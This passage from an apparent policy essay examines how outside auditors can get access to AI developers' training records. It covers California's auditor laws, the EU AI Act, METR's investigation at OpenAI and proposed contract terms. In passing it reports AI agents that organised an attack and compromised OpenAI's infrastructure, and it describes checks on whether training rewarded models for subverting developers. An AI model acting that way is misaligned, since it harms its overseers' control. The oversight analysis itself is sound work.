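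Brundage and colleagues also write that audits complement internal work, but they differ from the Forum on how much control auditors should have. The Forum describes developers engaging outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and to change the scope in response to what they find. Letting the developer choose the timing may do little harm when the question is whether a biological test measures the right skill. It matters much more when the question is whether the developer left out a training run. The Forum's report does not cover auditing in the wider sense, and its section on replication is about repeating safety tests, not training steps. That section warns that exact replication may be infeasible where it would reveal trade secrets.

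### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate the people who check AI systems. Neither obliges a developer to undergo a check.

The first lets the state recognise expert bodies. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must take steps by 1 January 2028 towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which are bodies that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the measurements to use. The agency must convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the Legislature. Each designated organisation must report every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after being designated.

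An early version of the bill encouraged developers to take part by offering them legal protection. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The summary of the final law includes no such incentive. Without one, the main benefit to a developer of opening its records to one of these organisations is a better reputation, unless customers or insurers start to ask for it.

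The second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, sets rules for auditors. The same agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits covered by the law. An auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Auditors may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably impair their independence, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules.

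The independence rule became narrower as the bill moved through the Legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final summary mentions only seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An engineer could apparently accept a job with a developer a week after approving its training record. A contract can restore the 12-month ban.

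For the fictional developer, the signed statement would mean that a registered auditor followed the required procedure. The developer could still have withheld the records of its second fine-tuning run, since neither law gives the auditor a right to demand them.

### Who can demand training records

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if the Commission is investigating serious risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article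 101, a provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to ask for other information could cover training records such as checkpoints, step logs and records of abandoned runs, though neither article mentions them, if the Commission needed them to check, say, a declared figure for computing power. But it cannot obtain records that a provider never kept, and the Act's documentation duties do not cover the records needed for a re-run.

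The United States has no comparable federal power. The Indian Express reported that two bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Congress has not passed either bill, so neither gives anyone access to records.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies made a voluntary pledge to President Trump at the end of September, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. The companies will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this work. The accord does not appoint a common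 auditor or prescribe a testing method. An evaluator would probably need some training records to judge how well a company monitors training, but the accord lets each company decide the details of access.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside leading labs. Evaluators who work there every day could notice an undisclosed training run, while a visitor with a prepared export could not. But the proposal is not law, and the evaluators' access would depend on the wording of the statute.

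Lawsuits are another possible way to obtain training records. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In American civil cases, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, which could include training logs, and judges can penalise a party that destroys them. But litigation is slow and a court may keep commercial secrets sealed, so the public could wait years and still not see the evidence.

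### How the terms shaped METR's evidence at OpenAI

For now, most outsiders in the United States see training records only on terms the developer accepts. METR's work at OpenAI in 2026 shows how much those terms can matter. An auditor of training records would face clauses like those Wijk and colleagues accepted for the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern and how the agents' behaviour arose during training, so the investigators could describe what the agents did but not ask which data or rewards had led to it. They also could not examine whether the main model involved, a research model, had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data. In the published report, OpenAI removed some context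 about how it had trained and used that model, citing intellectual property.

OpenAI first allowed two days on site, then extended this to six. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the team's view changed in big ways over the six days, and that it only learned how the agents had organised themselves on the last day. An honest report written after two days would probably have been quite misleading.

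METR charged no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The resulting dependence on OpenAI seems more important than the money. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. Their initial limit was 40 million tokens a minute, which OpenAI raised at their request to 180 million and then 400 million. OpenAI therefore controlled how much of the evidence they could analyse in the time available. An auditor with a few days to search a large training archive would need to agree on such limits in advance, and should use a model from another company.

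OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. METR kept the right to say whether it believed important information was missing, and stated at the top of the report that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted.

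Readers of other METR reports have had less or different help, even where the company was the same.

| Engagement in 2026 | Control over publication | What readers can learn about missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of four companies, February to March | Companies could redact | METR states that no other redaction was important to its conclusions |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | METR discloses that it needed approval |
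| Hugging Face investigation, July and August | OpenAI could redact non-public information | METR states whether important information is missing |
| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | Only a broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact | The researchers could not independently disclose redactions |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains the statement for the four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) said the June evaluation ran under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

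The monitoring pilot gave the outside researchers the deepest access but gave the public the least. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. If an auditor cannot say that something was redacted, a public summary that mentions no problems is weak evidence that the full report found none.

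Company devices are a reasonable protection against theft, but they let the developer control the auditor's tools and potentially see what the auditor searches for. In an audit of the example run, a developer that noticed a search for hospital names would know which claim was in doubt. The contract can forbid the developer to monitor the auditor's searches, but the auditor would struggle to detect a breach.

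Critics thought the Hugging Face terms were too narrow. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part in the investigation. He told The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, rejected secrecy as an excuse because outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, objected that there was no legal oversight or licensing.

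In its defence, METR says that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that harsh treatment could discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent.

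The defence is a good reason to have accepted the terms, because the likely alternative was a report by OpenAI alone. But it also supports much of the critics' case, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording, even if donations pay its salaries. A legal right of access would remove most of that reason.

### OpenAI's November agreements

The next set of agreements does cover training records. On 16 November, OpenAI announced work with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it will let assessors use some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, and that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

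*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, reproduces many of the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of OpenAI's interventions in training. One of the claims they will test is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within it. It can sample checkpoints and the model's recorded attempts at tasks.

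Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the monitoring pilot. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

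But OpenAI still decides much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the new terms a retreat from that promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that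 they may ask to speak to other employees.

The words "selected" and "relevant" in these agreements matter most to an auditor of training records. An assessor who receives selected checkpoints can test whether they support a claim, but has little chance of finding a run that OpenAI did not select. An ordinary employee might come across such a run in a list of jobs or a colleague's message.

### Contract terms for access to records

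Developers can fairly insist on strict handling of their checkpoints, but they have a much weaker case for deciding which checkpoints the auditor tests or what the auditor concludes. The Straits Times notes that companies fear evaluators' staff could carry secrets to rivals. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and restricts the most sensitive to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codenames. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

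A contract for checking a training record should settle these points before work starts:

- **Scope.** It names the claim, the dates, and every kind of run that could affect the claim, including abandoned runs and models that generated training data. The auditor may widen the scope if the evidence points outside it.
- **Records.** It lists the step logs, manifests, checkpoints, batches, reward code, approvals and cluster logs that the auditor may open. The developer keeps all of them until the auditor has finished.
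- **Sampling.** The developer seals the record first. The auditor then draws the sample, and the developer cannot replace any item in it.
- **Outside sources.** The developer authorises its cloud provider, chip suppliers and tracking services to answer the auditor directly.
- **People.** The auditor chooses whom to interview and can do so without a manager present. The developer promises not to punish anyone for answering.
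- **Tools.** The auditor may use their own checking software and an AI model from another company. If they must use the developer's devices, the developer may not monitor their searches or notes.
- **Time.** The contract fixes the number of days, the computing available and the right to return when new records appear.
- **Refusals.** The developer explains each refusal in writing by a set deadline. The auditor may publish the fact of the refusal and treat a missing record as a failed test.
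- **Publication.** The developer may correct factual errors and redact agreed categories of secret within a fixed period. It has no veto over conclusions, and the auditor may always say that a redaction exists and whether it matters.
- **Full report.** The developer's board receives the unredacted report, and so does a regulator where the law allows.
- **Money.** The fee does not depend on the result, and the developer cannot withhold it over an unwelcome finding. The report discloses the fee and any free computing. Nobody on the audit team takes a job with the developer for at least 12 months afterwards.
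- **Confidentiality.** The contract says who may see each kind of record, when the auditor must delete copies, and how quickly they must report a breach. It does not prevent anyone from reporting a crime or answering a court.
- **Expiry.** The report names the hash of the model it covers. The developer tells the auditor about any later training, and the auditor may announce that the finding no longer applies.
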